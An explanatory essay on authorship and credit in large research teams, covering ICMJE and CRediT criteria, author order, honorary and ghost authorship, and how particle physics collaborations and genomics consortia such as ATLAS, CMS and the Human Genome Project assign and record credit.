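# Authorship and Credit in Large AI Research Teams

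## What it means to be named as an author

Authorship in science is the practice of putting researchers' names on the work they publish, usually in a byline under the title. Universities, companies and funders use these names to give credit when they hire, promote and award grants. Readers use them to see who is responsible for the work if a number is wrong or someone suspects fraud. Both uses are easy with a paper by two people, since each probably knows most of what is in it. They are harder with reports on leading AI models. Some of these reports carry only a company's name, while the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 names thousands of people, none of whom can have followed all of the work.

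### Who counts as an author

UKRIO's *Good Authorship Practice* (2025), the guidance of the UK Research Integrity Office, starts from the fact that no universal standard for authorship exists. The best-known criteria come from medicine, where the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote them for its journals. They appear in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, and an author must meet all four:

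1. The person made a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. The person drafted the text or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content.
3. The person approved the final version.
4. The person agreed to answer for all of the work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

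Everyone who meets all four criteria belongs in the byline, and contributors who meet fewer belong in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did. Raising money, supervising the group in a general way, giving administrative support or correcting the language does not make someone an author on its own. ICMJE does not expect each author to have done every part of the work, but authors should know which colleague is responsible for which part and trust what those colleagues did. ICMJE (2026) has since added that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, which makes their promise to answer for those results somewhat more credible.

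A team might spend three months on a training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from its data. One researcher chooses the mixture of data, measures how the model improves, writes two sections of the paper, approves the final text and agrees to answer for it. She meets all four criteria. An engineer on the same team gets up at night when machines fail, restarts the run from the last saved copy and tracks down the faulty hardware. Without him there might be no model. But he never sees the draft, so he does not review or approve it, and he can hardly agree to answer for a text he has not read. The team thanks him in the acknowledgements.

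Whether the team has treated the engineer properly depends on the first criterion. If keeping the run alive was a substantial contribution to the design or the data, the team has broken the rules, because ICMJE wants everyone who meets the first criterion to have the chance to review, draft and approve the manuscript. A team may not withhold the draft from a colleague and then leave him out because he did not read it. If his work was only upkeep, the acknowledgement is correct. ICMJE does not define "substantial", and many disputes begin there. UKRIO suggests asking whether the work would have been meaningfully different without the person's input, and by that test the engineer has a good case for authorship.

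The engineer would also qualify more easily under some of the newer criteria. UKRIO reprints a version that Marcia McNutt and colleagues proposed in 2018, which counts creating new software as a qualifying contribution and no longer requires every author to work on the text. If he wrote the program that restarts the run after a failure, he would then only need to approve the submitted version and accept his share of the accountability. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has adapted the ICMJE list differently, adding the preparation of training and test data to the criterion about drafting. This change helps people who build datasets but does little for those who maintain the machines.

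### What the order of names tells a reader

ICMJE leaves the order of names to the authors, and conventions differ by field. In much of science, including most of machine learning, the first author is the person who did the most work. Joint first authors can mark their names with an asterisk. There is good evidence that first authors usually do hands-on work. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) matched papers' authors with accounts on GitHub, where most researchers share their code. In its sample, 69.8% of first authors had written code for the paper, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. The study left out papers with more than eleven authors, so its figures don't cover model reports with hundreds of names.

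The low figure for last authors reflects a second habit, which many laboratories combine with the first, of listing the senior person last, often the head of the group. Readers who know the custom assume that the first author did the work and the last author led it, and they give little credit to the people in between. In some fields the second-to-last place also signals seniority. The custom fits poorly with the ICMJE criteria, because general supervision does not qualify anyone for authorship. A group leader who is listed last should also have helped to shape the study and its text.

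Alphabetical order tells the reader nothing about who did what. The difficulty is to know when one is looking at it, because a list that runs by contribution can fall into alphabetical order by accident. If a paper has *n* authors, the chance of this is 1/*n*!, that is, one half for two authors and about 3 in 10 million for ten. Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, used this to separate choice from accident. Of 100 papers with two authors each, accident alone would put 50 in alphabetical order. If 75 are in that order, the best estimate is that 50 pairs chose it and that half of the other 50 landed there by luck. For a single paper the formula is

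(*a* − 1/*n*!) / (1 − 1/*n*!),

where *a* is 1 if the names are in alphabetical order and 0 if they are not. The average over many papers estimates the share of teams that chose the alphabet on purpose.

In 2011, 15.9% of papers with several authors listed them alphabetically, but Waltman estimates that only 3.7% did so intentionally, down from 8.9% in 1981. Intentional alphabetical order is still common in a few fields. Between 2007 and 2011, authors chose it for 73% of papers in mathematics, 58% in economics and 57% in particle physics, where the average paper had almost 19 authors. In the theory and methods branch of computer science, the figure was 33%.

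Computer science as a whole therefore mixes the conventions, so readers need to know the venue to interpret author order. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), a study of how computer scientists' output changes over a career, had to account for this before using author positions. Its test flagged 630 of 5,622 journals and conferences (11.2%) as venues where alphabetical order was both widespread and too frequent to be chance. A first author in one of these venues may be listed first only because of their surname.

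Readers are worse at interpreting author order than they believe. In a Georgia Tech article on contribution statements, Henry Sauermann said that many scientists think they know what the order means, but that the meaning is unclear when they are pressed for detail. In *The Researcher as a Consumer of Scientific Publication*, Maciejovsky, Budescu and Ariely (2008) studied how 351 academics and graduate students in economics, psychology and marketing assigned credit. The order of names changed how much credit they gave each author. Economists and psychologists followed the strong customs of their own fields, but marketing had no firm custom, and this harmed the way people in that field assigned credit. Large AI projects draw on people from several fields, so their readers are probably confused in the same way.

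*The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) uses evolutionary game theory to study why a field would keep an author order that hides who contributed most. In this kind of model, habits spread when the people who follow them do well. The paper groups alphabetical and senior-last orders together because neither ranks all the authors by contribution. In its first model, such orders take hold when the researchers who give up a better place are also under the strongest pressure to adapt, for example senior authors who manage many collaborations. The model shows how such a custom could arise, but does not establish how it arose in any particular field.

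### CRediT: saying what each person did

If order is such a poor signal, the obvious remedy is to write down what each person did. A contribution statement does this, and many publishers now ask for one in a standard form called CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, from the National Information Standards Organization, which maintains the scheme, define 14 roles:

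- **Ideas and planning:** conceptualization, methodology, supervision, project administration, funding acquisition.
- **Doing the research:** investigation, data curation, formal analysis, software, validation, resources.
- **Presenting it:** visualization, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing.

The three groups are for convenience; the standard lists the roles without grouping them. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. A journal may ask whether a person's part in a role was "lead", "equal" or "supporting", although NISO's *For researchers* says this is optional.

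*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes a table with a row for each of its eleven authors, in byline order, and a column for each of the 14 roles. The table fits on part of a page, but one for 3,000 people would have 42,000 cells.

The makers of CRediT insist, with good reason, that it does not decide who is an author. Its roles describe the kind of work a person did but not the amount, so someone who fixed one bug and someone who wrote the whole training program can both appear under "software". ICMJE says that some of the roles, such as funding acquisition, are not enough on their own for authorship. No role covers approving the final text or agreeing to answer for it, which make up half of ICMJE's requirements. NISO therefore wants journals to give roles to the people in the acknowledgements as well as to the authors. The night-shift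 engineer could appear under "software" or "resources", which includes computing resources, whether or not he is an author. ICMJE welcomes contribution statements but points out that they don't settle how much work, and of what quality, qualifies someone as an author.

### Gift and ghost authorship

A byline can mislead by including too many people or too few. Gift authorship means naming someone as an author who did not contribute enough to deserve it, perhaps as thanks, out of courtesy or in the hope of a favour in return. COPE's *How to recognise potential authorship problems* (2023), a guide for editors from the Committee on Publication Ethics, separates this from guest authorship, where a team adds a well-known name to make the paper look more impressive. The two overlap, and many researchers call both "honorary" authorship. Ghost authorship means leaving out someone who qualifies as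 an author, though that person may still appear in the acknowledgements. According to COPE, statisticians who helped to design company-funded drug trials have often been ghost authors.

Estimates of how common gift authorship is depend heavily on the question asked. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, pooled 19 surveys of researchers about one of their own papers. When respondents were given no criteria, 26% thought that at least one co-author had not earned authorship. When they were referred to the ICMJE criteria, 18% did. When they were asked what their co-authors had actually done, 51% described at least one whose only tasks, such as recruiting patients or obtaining funds, fall short of those criteria. The surveys were weak, mostly with response rates below half, and they covered medicine, not computing.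 Even so, the wide gap between 18% and 51% suggests that many researchers know the rule but do not apply it to their colleagues.

Gift authorship is routine in some departments. In ten surveys pooled for *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent*, 20% of health researchers reported that their department put a senior member's name on every paper it submitted. About half of the respondents thought this was never or rarely justified.

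Ghost authors are harder to count because their names are missing from the record. Code archives offer one way to look for them, since they log who changed what. Brown and colleagues found that 28.6% of 19,900 papers had at least one code contributor whom their matching program could not pair with any author. That figure overstates the problem. When they checked 200 of these people by hand, they confirmed only 39% as non-authors. Another 30.5% were probably authors whom the program had missed, and the rest remained unclear. Changing the code also doesn't make someone an author under the ICMJE criteria. The study does show that some people who write code for research papers are left out of the byline, and that their number varies little with team size.

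The length of an author list does not by itself prove that names were wrongly added or left out, because the number of names has to fit the amount of work. COPE advises editors to be suspicious of a simple case report with a dozen authors and of a large clinical trial with only one.

### The kinds of document

Editors can apply such rules only to papers submitted to them, and much of the writing about AI is not. Documents about AI differ mainly in whether outside experts examine them before publication (peer review).

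| Document | What it is | Outside review before it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | A paper in a scholarly periodical | Yes: an editor sends it to outside experts and can demand changes or refuse it |
| Conference paper | A paper for a scientific meeting; in machine learning, the main form of publication | Yes, at the major conferences: volunteer researchers review it to a fixed timetable |
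| Preprint | A paper that its authors post on a public server themselves | No: the server's staff may screen it for topic and form, but do not vouch for the results |
| Technical report | A laboratory's own account of a model and how it built it | No |
| System card | A laboratory's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, issued with its release | No, although outside testers sometimes supply some of the results |

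Many machine-learning papers start as preprints and later pass peer review at a conference. A laboratory may also post its technical report on a preprint server, which makes the report look like a scientific paper even though it hasn't been reviewed. Outside testing of a model is not peer review of its system card, because the laboratory still decides what the card includes.

ICMJE accepts a group's name as author if the paper also identifies the individuals who take responsibility, while ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, does not permit collective authorship. Neither organization's rules apply to a report that a company publishes on its own website. The company can name everyone who worked on the model, a few leaders or nobody, and it does not have to explain what being listed means.

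## Particle physics: everyone who built and ran the experiment signs

Experimental particle physicists worked out decades ago what a place on a very long author list should mean. They record high-energy particle collisions with detectors that can take thousands of people more than ten years to design and build. Two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, each run a detector at the largest collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each collaboration lists all its qualified members as authors on every physics paper, whether or not they took part in the analysis.

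### From a handful of names to 5,154

In the 1950s a small group at one or two institutions could still run a particle experiment. As late as 1967 the physicist Alan Thorndike described "the experimenter" as a composite of three people, or "more likely five or eight". The American Institute of Physics reprinted his remark in its 2019 history *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd*.

Teams were already growing by then. In the 1960s groups from several institutions began to work together on bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which particles leave visible tracks, according to *The LEP Legacy*. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) dates the sharp change in physics to the 1970s. The average number of authors per paper climbs steeply after that point, but if the big collaborations' papers are excluded, it grows slowly and steadily for decades. *A quantitative perspective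 on ethics in large team science* (Petersen, Pavlidis and Semendeferi, 2014) found the same turning point in papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters*. During the 1970s the spread in their team sizes became larger than the average size, because a few very large teams had begun to publish alongside many small ones.

The four collaborations at LEP, the collider that came before the LHC, had about 1,730 authors between them. *Who is the best connected scientist?*, a study of co-author networks from 2000, found that large physics collaborations typically listed 200 to 500 people, and the longest list in its data had 1,681 names. Author lists grew again at the LHC, where 2,926 people from 169 institutions signed the 2008 paper describing the ATLAS detector, written before the collider was running (The Scholarly Kitchen, *The Large Hadron Collider/ATLAS at CERN*, 2008). The 2012 ATLAS and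 CMS papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had 2,932 and 2,898 authors respectively, by Raynaud's count.

ATLAS and CMS set a record of 5,154 authors in 2015, when they combined their data to measure the Higgs boson's mass. Nine of the paper's 33 pages describe the experiment and the rest list the authors, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). The two discovery papers had more signatures combined, 5,830, so the record came from joining two author lists, not from growth in either team. Horizons' *A new world record for participating authors* reports that a 2021 paper on vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 has since passed that record.

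In a statement to a European working group, ATLAS (2020) explained why it lists everyone as an author. A result depends on the people who built and calibrated the detector, wrote the software and simulated the collisions, as well as on those who analysed the data. ATLAS therefore treats all its members as equal shareholders in the data. If only the analysts signed, few people would want to spend years on calibration.

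### How a newcomer earns a signature

Membership alone doesn't make someone an author. ATLAS has over 6,000 active members but only a little over 2,500 authors, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025). At CMS a newcomer qualifies in four steps, which appear on CMS's *Paper Tool Management Website* and in the constitution that CMS (2015) adopted:

1. The newcomer joins the team of a member institution and registers as a doctoral student, physicist or engineer. They must then belong to CMS for at least a year.
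2. They complete six months of service work, or four months if they registered after 1 July 2025.
3. Their institution pays a share of the cost of maintaining and operating the detector. It owes this for physicists and engineers but not for doctoral students.
4. The newcomer then becomes an author automatically, unless the leader of the institution's team blocks the name.

Service work means technical work and shifts that keep the experiment running. At ATLAS, the newcomer's team leader chooses a qualification task and asks a technical supervisor to approve it, according to the ATLAS (2017) registration form. Service work continues after qualification. The Max Planck Institute for Physics' *OTP Overview* sets out what one German institute owed ATLAS in 2016 for its 32 authors. They had to cover 456 shifts in control rooms or on call, about 14 each, with night and weekend shifts in the main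 control room counting 1.3 times. They also owed expert work, such as managing software, equal to about a quarter of a full-time post per author. By the institute's way of counting, this comes to roughly a hundred eight-hour days per author a year.

The night-shift engineer, whose case is doubtful under the ICMJE criteria, would therefore have a good claim to authorship here. CMS includes engineers on the same conditions as physicists, and it requires much less involvement in any single paper than the ICMJE criteria do. Suppose a doctoral student registers in September 2025 and finishes her four months of service the next spring. She would sign every CMS physics paper whose author list is drawn up from September 2026 onward, including papers based on data that others recorded while she was still at school.

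Names also stay on the list after people leave. Someone who has been active in CMS for at least a year keeps signing for one more year, unless the team leader objects, and the same applies to authors who die. ATLAS also allows a year. CMS gives people who retire or leave the field after helping to build the detector an extra four months for every year they were signing members before 2010, up to four years. A physicist with nine such years could sign for three years beyond the usual one. The extra time makes sense as a reward for construction work, which produced no physics papers at the time, but it means that some people sign papers begun after they left.

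ATLAS lists all its authors alphabetically. CMS groups its authors by institution, then lists them alphabetically within each one. Georges Aad, a relatively junior physicist when the Higgs papers came out, was listed first on ATLAS papers for years until M. Aaboud replaced him in 2016.

A CMS author can decline to sign a particular paper without leaving the collaboration by telling the chair of the Authorship Committee. Jeremy Birnholtz, who studies scientific collaboration, spent nine weeks at CERN in the summer of 2004 and interviewed 32 people connected with ATLAS and CMS, from first-year students to leaders. One physicist he interviewed had used a similar right to take his name off a prominent paper because he thought it was wrong and could not have defended it in a seminar. The physicist had read all but two of the 250 papers that carried his name, and those two were in Russian. Birnholtz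 found him unusually diligent, as most of the others said they were listed as authors on papers they had never read.

### Review inside the collaboration

The collaborations can accept such loose ties between author and paper because they check results heavily before publishing them. A small team does the analysis, writes it up and often presents it at internal meetings. At CMS, the physics coordinators and the chair of the publications committee then appoint an Analysis Review Committee to examine the work. The physics coordinators oversee approval of the result, and the publications committee oversees approval of the paper. ATLAS uses a similar body, called an editorial board, for its papers, and the analysis team supports each paper with a more detailed internal note.

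The draft also goes to the whole collaboration, and any member can send comments. It can go to a journal only after final approval. The head of the secretariat at one LHC experiment told Birnholtz that her office submitted every paper and that individual members could not. Several physicists said that releasing a result early could get someone expelled. If a member submitted a paper without approval, the leaders of CMS could tell the journal's editors that the collaboration did not endorse it.

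These internal reviewers have an advantage over a journal's referees because they know the detector and can work with the data, but they are less independent because they will usually sign the paper. The process is also slow. ATLAS admits that a review can outlast a student's or postdoctoral researcher's contract, and that long arguments over an unfamiliar method may discourage people from trying one. Not everyone can take part in every review, either. The University of Liverpool's *Elected ATLAS Publication committee chair* puts the collaboration's recent output at more than 100 journal articles a year, or about two a week.

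CERN also guards against error by building two experiments that can look for the same thing. A CERN history hosted by the American Physical Society traces this practice to UA1 and UA2, the "sister experiments" that discovered the W and Z bosons in the early 1980s. ATLAS and CMS follow the same pattern, with different detectors and separate teams, so a faulty component in one should not affect the other. For the 2015 mass measurement, each collaboration studied two types of Higgs boson decay, and the results agreed across both decays and both detectors, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions at*. This agreement is much stronger evidence than 5,154 signatures, although a mistake in something both experiments rely on, such as a theoretical calculation, could still affect both results.

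### OPERA: a wrong result with a long byline

OPERA, a smaller collaboration, severely tested this way of working in 2011. Its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy recorded neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, from a beam produced at CERN about 730 kilometres away. In September the collaboration announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. If true, this would overturn a basic principle of Einstein's theory of relativity. After looking for a mistake for months, the team published the result as a preprint and invited other physicists to find one.

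About 15 members, including Luca Stanco, a senior physicist from Padua, declined to sign the paper, mainly because they thought the result was too preliminary to publish. In November the collaboration repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one possible source of error, and got the same answer. Some of those who had declined then signed the revised paper. But both measurements were wrong because they used the same faulty timing equipment.

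OPERA's own members found the error that winter. A fibre-optic cable that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver to the experiment's main clock was not fully screwed in. The signal reached the clock late, so the clock ran behind and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. To find out how long the cable had been loose, physicists compared OPERA's records with those of LVD, another detector in the same laboratory. Some particles from cosmic rays had passed through both, and the difference between the two recorded times was shifted by about 73 billionths of a second from 2008 until the end of 2011. In the spring of 2012 a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found that they travelled no faster than light. Four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, confirmed this in a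 new run in May.

By then OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, had resigned. They stepped down at the end of March after a no-confidence vote fell short of the majority needed to remove them. The two people who had led the collaboration and presented its result therefore answered for the error, rather than everyone on the byline or whoever had last handled the cable.

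Internal review failed to catch a loose connection, though many people had examined the measurement. Independent detectors did better, but OPERA had no sister experiment ready to repeat the measurement with the same precision before the announcement. The right not to sign protected the doubters' reputations and made their disagreement known inside the field. But because a byline shows only who signed, an outsider reading the preprint could not have known that anyone was missing, or why.

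### Judging one person among thousands

The information scientist Blaise Cronin coined the word "hyperauthorship" in a 2001 paper about long author lists. He contrasted them with what he called the standard model of scholarly publishing, in which an author is accountable for what a paper contains. Cronin warned that the new practice made it difficult for promotion committees to evaluate individuals and for anyone to assure the quality of large projects.

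*Report from the IUPAP Commission on Particles and Fields (C11)* (Herten, 2008) presents the conclusions of a working group of the international physics union, with members from ATLAS, CMS and other experiments. The group held that publication lists and the standing of journals could no longer be the main basis for judging experimental particle physicists. It proposed that collaborations keep public records of who wrote internal notes, gave talks and held positions of responsibility. It also suggested marking some names in the byline as principal authors.

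ATLAS has adopted parts of this. Its internal notes name the people who did each analysis and describe their contributions, and a database records the posts members have held. But only members can see the notes and the database, so an outside committee learns about a member's contributions and posts through a CV or a letter of reference. ATLAS opposes publishing the notes because analysis is already the easiest work to recognise, and it fears that drawing more attention to analysis would drive people away from hardware and operations.

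The collaboration has also resisted shorter bylines. In 2019 it asked a group of members whether people should be able to publish technical papers based on its simulated data under their own names. After four months the group advised against it, fearing that members might neglect slow calibration work for quick software projects and that teams might quarrel over who belonged on the shorter lists. These fears are reasonable, but under the policy someone with an original idea cannot point to a paper to show that the idea was theirs.

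Conference talks give physicists some of the individual recognition that a shared author list doesn't, because a talk usually has one speaker. The collaborations choose who speaks for them, and physicists see being chosen as a sign of esteem. ATLAS ranks candidates by their contributions, nominations from project leaders and others, and the time since their last talk. Candidates must have done a minimum amount of technical work in the past three years, and doing more improves their rank. Since September 2020, members have also been able to volunteer for particular talks. Holding a post in the collaboration also brings recognition, especially the post of convener, who leads a working group. Some posts are elected and others appointed, and ATLAS concedes that outsiders often don't understand what a convener does.

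Yacoob wrote in *Individual recognition* (2015) that hiring in particle physics has to depend mostly on letters of reference and on details of what a candidate did. This works among people who know the experiment, but much less well elsewhere. Yacoob started an ATLAS group at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, where a government subsidy rewarded publications but excluded papers with more than 100 authors. His ATLAS papers therefore counted for nothing in his job, even while the university was inviting him to lecture on the Higgs boson. When he refused these terms, the university disciplined him, and it cleared his record only after outside mediation. In 2015 the Times Higher Education rankings also began to leave out papers with more than 1,000 authors (Times Higher Education, *Is mass authorship destroying the credibility of papers?*, 2015).

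### What observers found at CERN

Scholars who have studied these collaborations disagree about how far the individual disappears. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina observed physicists and molecular biologists in their laboratories and compared them in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). She concluded that in particle physics the collaboration had replaced the individual as the producer of knowledge. Even conference talks seemed collective to her, because the group considered which young members needed to be seen. In "The Collective Author" (2003), the historian Peter Galison approached the question through the history of physics experiments. He also doubted that anyone could trace a collaboration's knowledge back to each contributor in detail.

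Birnholtz's interviews suggest that physicists still compete for jobs as individuals, even though the byline hides what each person contributed. He looked up 20 of the people he had interviewed in a publication database and found a median of 105.5 papers, ranging from none to 603. Since one can learn almost nothing about a person from such a list, the physicists spoke constantly about "getting noticed". They could get noticed by solving a hard technical problem, giving talks or taking on a post. But leaders assigned the most visible tasks, and they tended to choose people they had already noticed.

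This makes young researchers depend heavily on their supervisors. One woman told Birnholtz that she had delivered her part of the detector on time, but management then put a man in charge who had visited the laboratory once, to borrow screwdrivers. Her work had left no formal record, so she had little to point to. Several participants, particularly women, said their supervisors did not take their contributions seriously. But a senior physicist thought large collaborations could help talented students, who can impress people from many countries and do not depend on one professor's opinion.

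Birnholtz recruited his 32 participants partly through one another's recommendations and spoke to them four years before the LHC started, so his study cannot show how common their experiences were or are. Some rules have also changed since. Participants told him that older colleagues' service could earn authorship for others at the same institution, but CMS now requires people who joined in 2015 or later to do the qualifying work themselves.

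Later and larger surveys point the same way, though. A European committee for particle physics asked 1,355 people about recognition. *Recognition of individuals in large collaborations* (Joint ECFA-ApPEC-NuPECC Working Group, 2022) summarised their answers as significant "unhappiness", above all among early-career scientists in large collaborations. The committee had also contacted the leaders of 29 experiments. According to APPEC (2022), the European consortium for astroparticle physics, these leaders thought individual achievement was markedly harder to recognise in large collaborations than in medium-sized ones. They named technical work on hardware and software as a particular challenge, even though the system lists everyone precisely so that such work gets credit.

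### Prizes

ATLAS tries to correct this with its own prizes, including an Outstanding Achievement Award for individuals or small teams. The award recognises work on the detector, software and other technical tasks, but not physics analysis. Outside prizes have mostly gone to a few famous physicists. The Nobel Prize in Physics can go to at most three people. Carlo Rubbia shared it in 1984 for the discovery of the W and Z bosons, to which about 200 collaborators had contributed, and 20 years later physicists at CERN were still telling Birnholtz the story as a warning. The 2013 prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, and nobody from ATLAS or CMS shared it. Petersen and colleagues argue that the limit of three no longer suits the way physicists work.

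The Breakthrough Prize, which technology entrepreneurs founded in 2012, has changed how it divides awards for large collaborations. It first honoured the Higgs discovery by giving 3 million dollars to seven leaders of the LHC project and its experiments. In 2016 it awarded another 3 million dollars for the detection of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. The three founders of the LIGO observatory shared 1 million, and 1,012 other contributors shared the rest, nearly 2,000 dollars each.

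In 2025 the prize for fundamental physics went to four LHC collaborations, ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb, with no individuals singled out. The organisers counted as winners all 13,508 people who, by July 2024, had signed papers based on the collider's second run. An equal split of the 3 million dollars would have given each person about 222 dollars. The collaborations instead donated all of it to a CERN foundation to pay for doctoral students to spend time doing research at the laboratory.

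## Genomics: consortium names, tiers of contributors and shared data

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort by laboratories in six countries, and the company Celera Genomics each published a draft of the human genome in the same week of February 2001. Their author lists were similar in length, with 249 names for the public project and 274 for Celera, but the two teams presented their people quite differently.

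### The two genome papers

The public project's paper, *Initial sequencing and analysis of the human genome*, appeared under the name of the International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium, with individual names sorted by centre and task. These were only a selection of the contributors. *Supplementary Information for Initial Sequencing and Analysis of the Human Genome* (2001) lists far more, including hundreds at Washington University alone. Baylor College of Medicine included former employees and marked them with asterisks. The longer list is not exact, since five names appear twice under the US Joint Genome Institute.

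Separate headings cover sequence analysis, the DNA databases and "scientific management". The managers include Aristides Patrinos of the US Department of Energy and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Both organisations helped to pay for the project, and PubMed, the main search service for medical literature, lists both men among the paper's authors. Under the ICMJE criteria, funding or general management alone would not have qualified them as authors.

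Celera listed individuals in the byline of *The sequence of the human genome* (Venter, Adams and colleagues, 2001). The company's president, Craig Venter, comes first, followed by two vice-presidents, Mark Adams and Eugene Myers. The first 35 names are not in alphabetical order. The next 13 run alphabetically from Bolanos to Remington, and then the alphabet starts again at Abu-Threideh. A reader can guess that the leaders come first and that each alphabetical run is a team or a rank, but the order doesn't show what each person did. Reuters Events' report on the paper, *Celera publishes analysis of human genome*, named only Venter, Adams and Myers as authors.

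Celera also relied on data from its rival, the public project. According to the abstract of *The sequence of the human genome*, the company's own data covered the genome about 5.1 times over. Celera then cut the public project's sequence into short pieces and added them, which raised the coverage to about eight times. More than a third of the total came from the public laboratories. Celera could use their data because the laboratories had put it in the public domain, but supplying the data did not make anyone an author of Celera's paper.

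### Authors and collaborators in MEDLINE

A corporate byline makes a paper harder to index and cite. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) runs MEDLINE, the index behind most of PubMed. NLM listed the public genome paper under its individual authors, beginning with Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute, and put the consortium last. This followed NLM's rule, in force from 2001 until April 2006, of placing a group's name after all the personal names. Scientists now usually cite the paper as "Lander et al."

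The Council of Science Editors (CSE 2005) complained that papers by groups were hard to find in databases and led to citation errors and wrong citation counts. It asked journals to distinguish the named authors, who accept responsibility for an article, from group members who contributed to the work but are not authors. In 2008 the National Library of Medicine (NLM) began to credit those members by recording them as "collaborators".

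NLM's *Authorship in MEDLINE* sets out the current rules. For example, a byline might contain only the name "Yeast Genome Consortium", while the article identifies a writing group of five people and a membership of 200 that includes those five. MEDLINE would list the consortium as a group author, the five writers as personal authors and all 200 members as collaborators, so the five would appear twice. If the journal left the consortium's name out of the byline, MEDLINE would record no collaborators.

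An ordinary PubMed search for a member's name finds the paper whether or not that person is in the author field. But a search of the author field alone misses the other 195 people, so a hiring committee that counted papers this way would not count this one for them.

### The UK Biobank paper, tier by tier

UK Biobank is a long-running health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (2025) reports the complete DNA sequences of nearly all of them. Four drug companies, a sequencing institute, the biobank itself and a maker of sequencing machines worked on it, and the paper in *Nature* credits people at five levels:

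1. **The byline** contains only the UK Biobank Whole-Genome Sequencing Consortium.
2. **The writing group**, at the end of the paper, has 23 members. Four of them are the contacts for questions, one from each drug company.
3. **The lists by organisation** name 208 people under seven headings, including the 23 writers again. The largest group, 75 people, comes from the Wellcome Sanger Institute and its software partner Velsera. The smallest is three people from Illumina, which made the machines.
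4. **The full membership** of the consortium is in an online supplement.
5. **The acknowledgements** thank support staff, the volunteers and a few named technical specialists.

Customs for ordering names within an organisation vary. AstraZeneca's list opens with three members of the writing group, then runs alphabetically from Deevi to Taiy, and ends with Slavé Petrovski, the company's contact for the paper.

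A contribution statement adds information missing from the lists by grouping people under six tasks, from leadership to sequencing and figure preparation. It uses its own headings instead of the CRediT roles. This especially helps laboratory staff. Richard Rance and Paul Voak, who were listed in the 2001 supplement among the Sanger Institute's contributors, now appear in the article itself and under "DNA sequencing and sample preparation".

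The statement is ambiguous, though, because it identifies people by their initials and "M.P." fits three of them. It also doesn't match the membership of the writing group. Liping Hou and Neil Marriott are in the group but are not credited with writing, while David Jackson and Nevena Miletic are credited with writing but are not in the group.

This structure has been hard to record in databases. The record of the preprint *Whole-genome sequencing of half-a-million UK Biobank participants* (Li, Carss and colleagues, 2023) names four people and the consortium, with Shuwei Li first. In the published version, Li is second to last in the writing group. In its entry for *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, the UK Health Security Agency's research portal lists the headings as authors, so "GSK", "Illumina" and "Manuscript Writing Group" each get credit for the paper.

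Under NLM's rules, the 23 writers clearly qualify as authors, but the status of the other 185 people is in some doubt. They look like collaborators because they belong to a group named in the byline, although a footnote on the first page describes the whole list as "authors".

### Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale: releasing data before publishing

Most of the people on such lists produce data, and in genomics they have often had to make it public before they could publish anything about it. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to put new human DNA sequence into public databases every day. Until then, US funders had allowed researchers six months to release their data.

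*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily sharing of sequences to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, already shared sequences daily to check their quality and coordinate the work. They proposed the same for the human genome, where early release would also make genes harder to patent. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so they could insist on daily sharing. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their own data policies to stay in the project.

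Daily release created a problem of credit. A laboratory could spend years producing a genome, only for someone else to download it and publish the main findings first. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the project revised its rules several times between 1998 and 2003 to explain how people could use the data while being fair to those who produced it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI 2012) says that few people paid attention to limits on the use of released genomes until early 2002, when an open dispute began.

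The Wellcome Trust brought about 40 data producers, users, editors and funders to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003. Their report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), reaffirmed the Bermuda principles and divided responsibility among funders, producers and users. Funders would require early release from projects meant to serve the whole field. Producers would release their data and publish a description of their plans. Users would cite the producers and respect their interest in publishing the first full analysis. A researcher who found one interesting gene in a newly released fish genome could therefore publish that finding, but would be expected to leave the first full analysis of the genome to the laboratory that had sequenced it.

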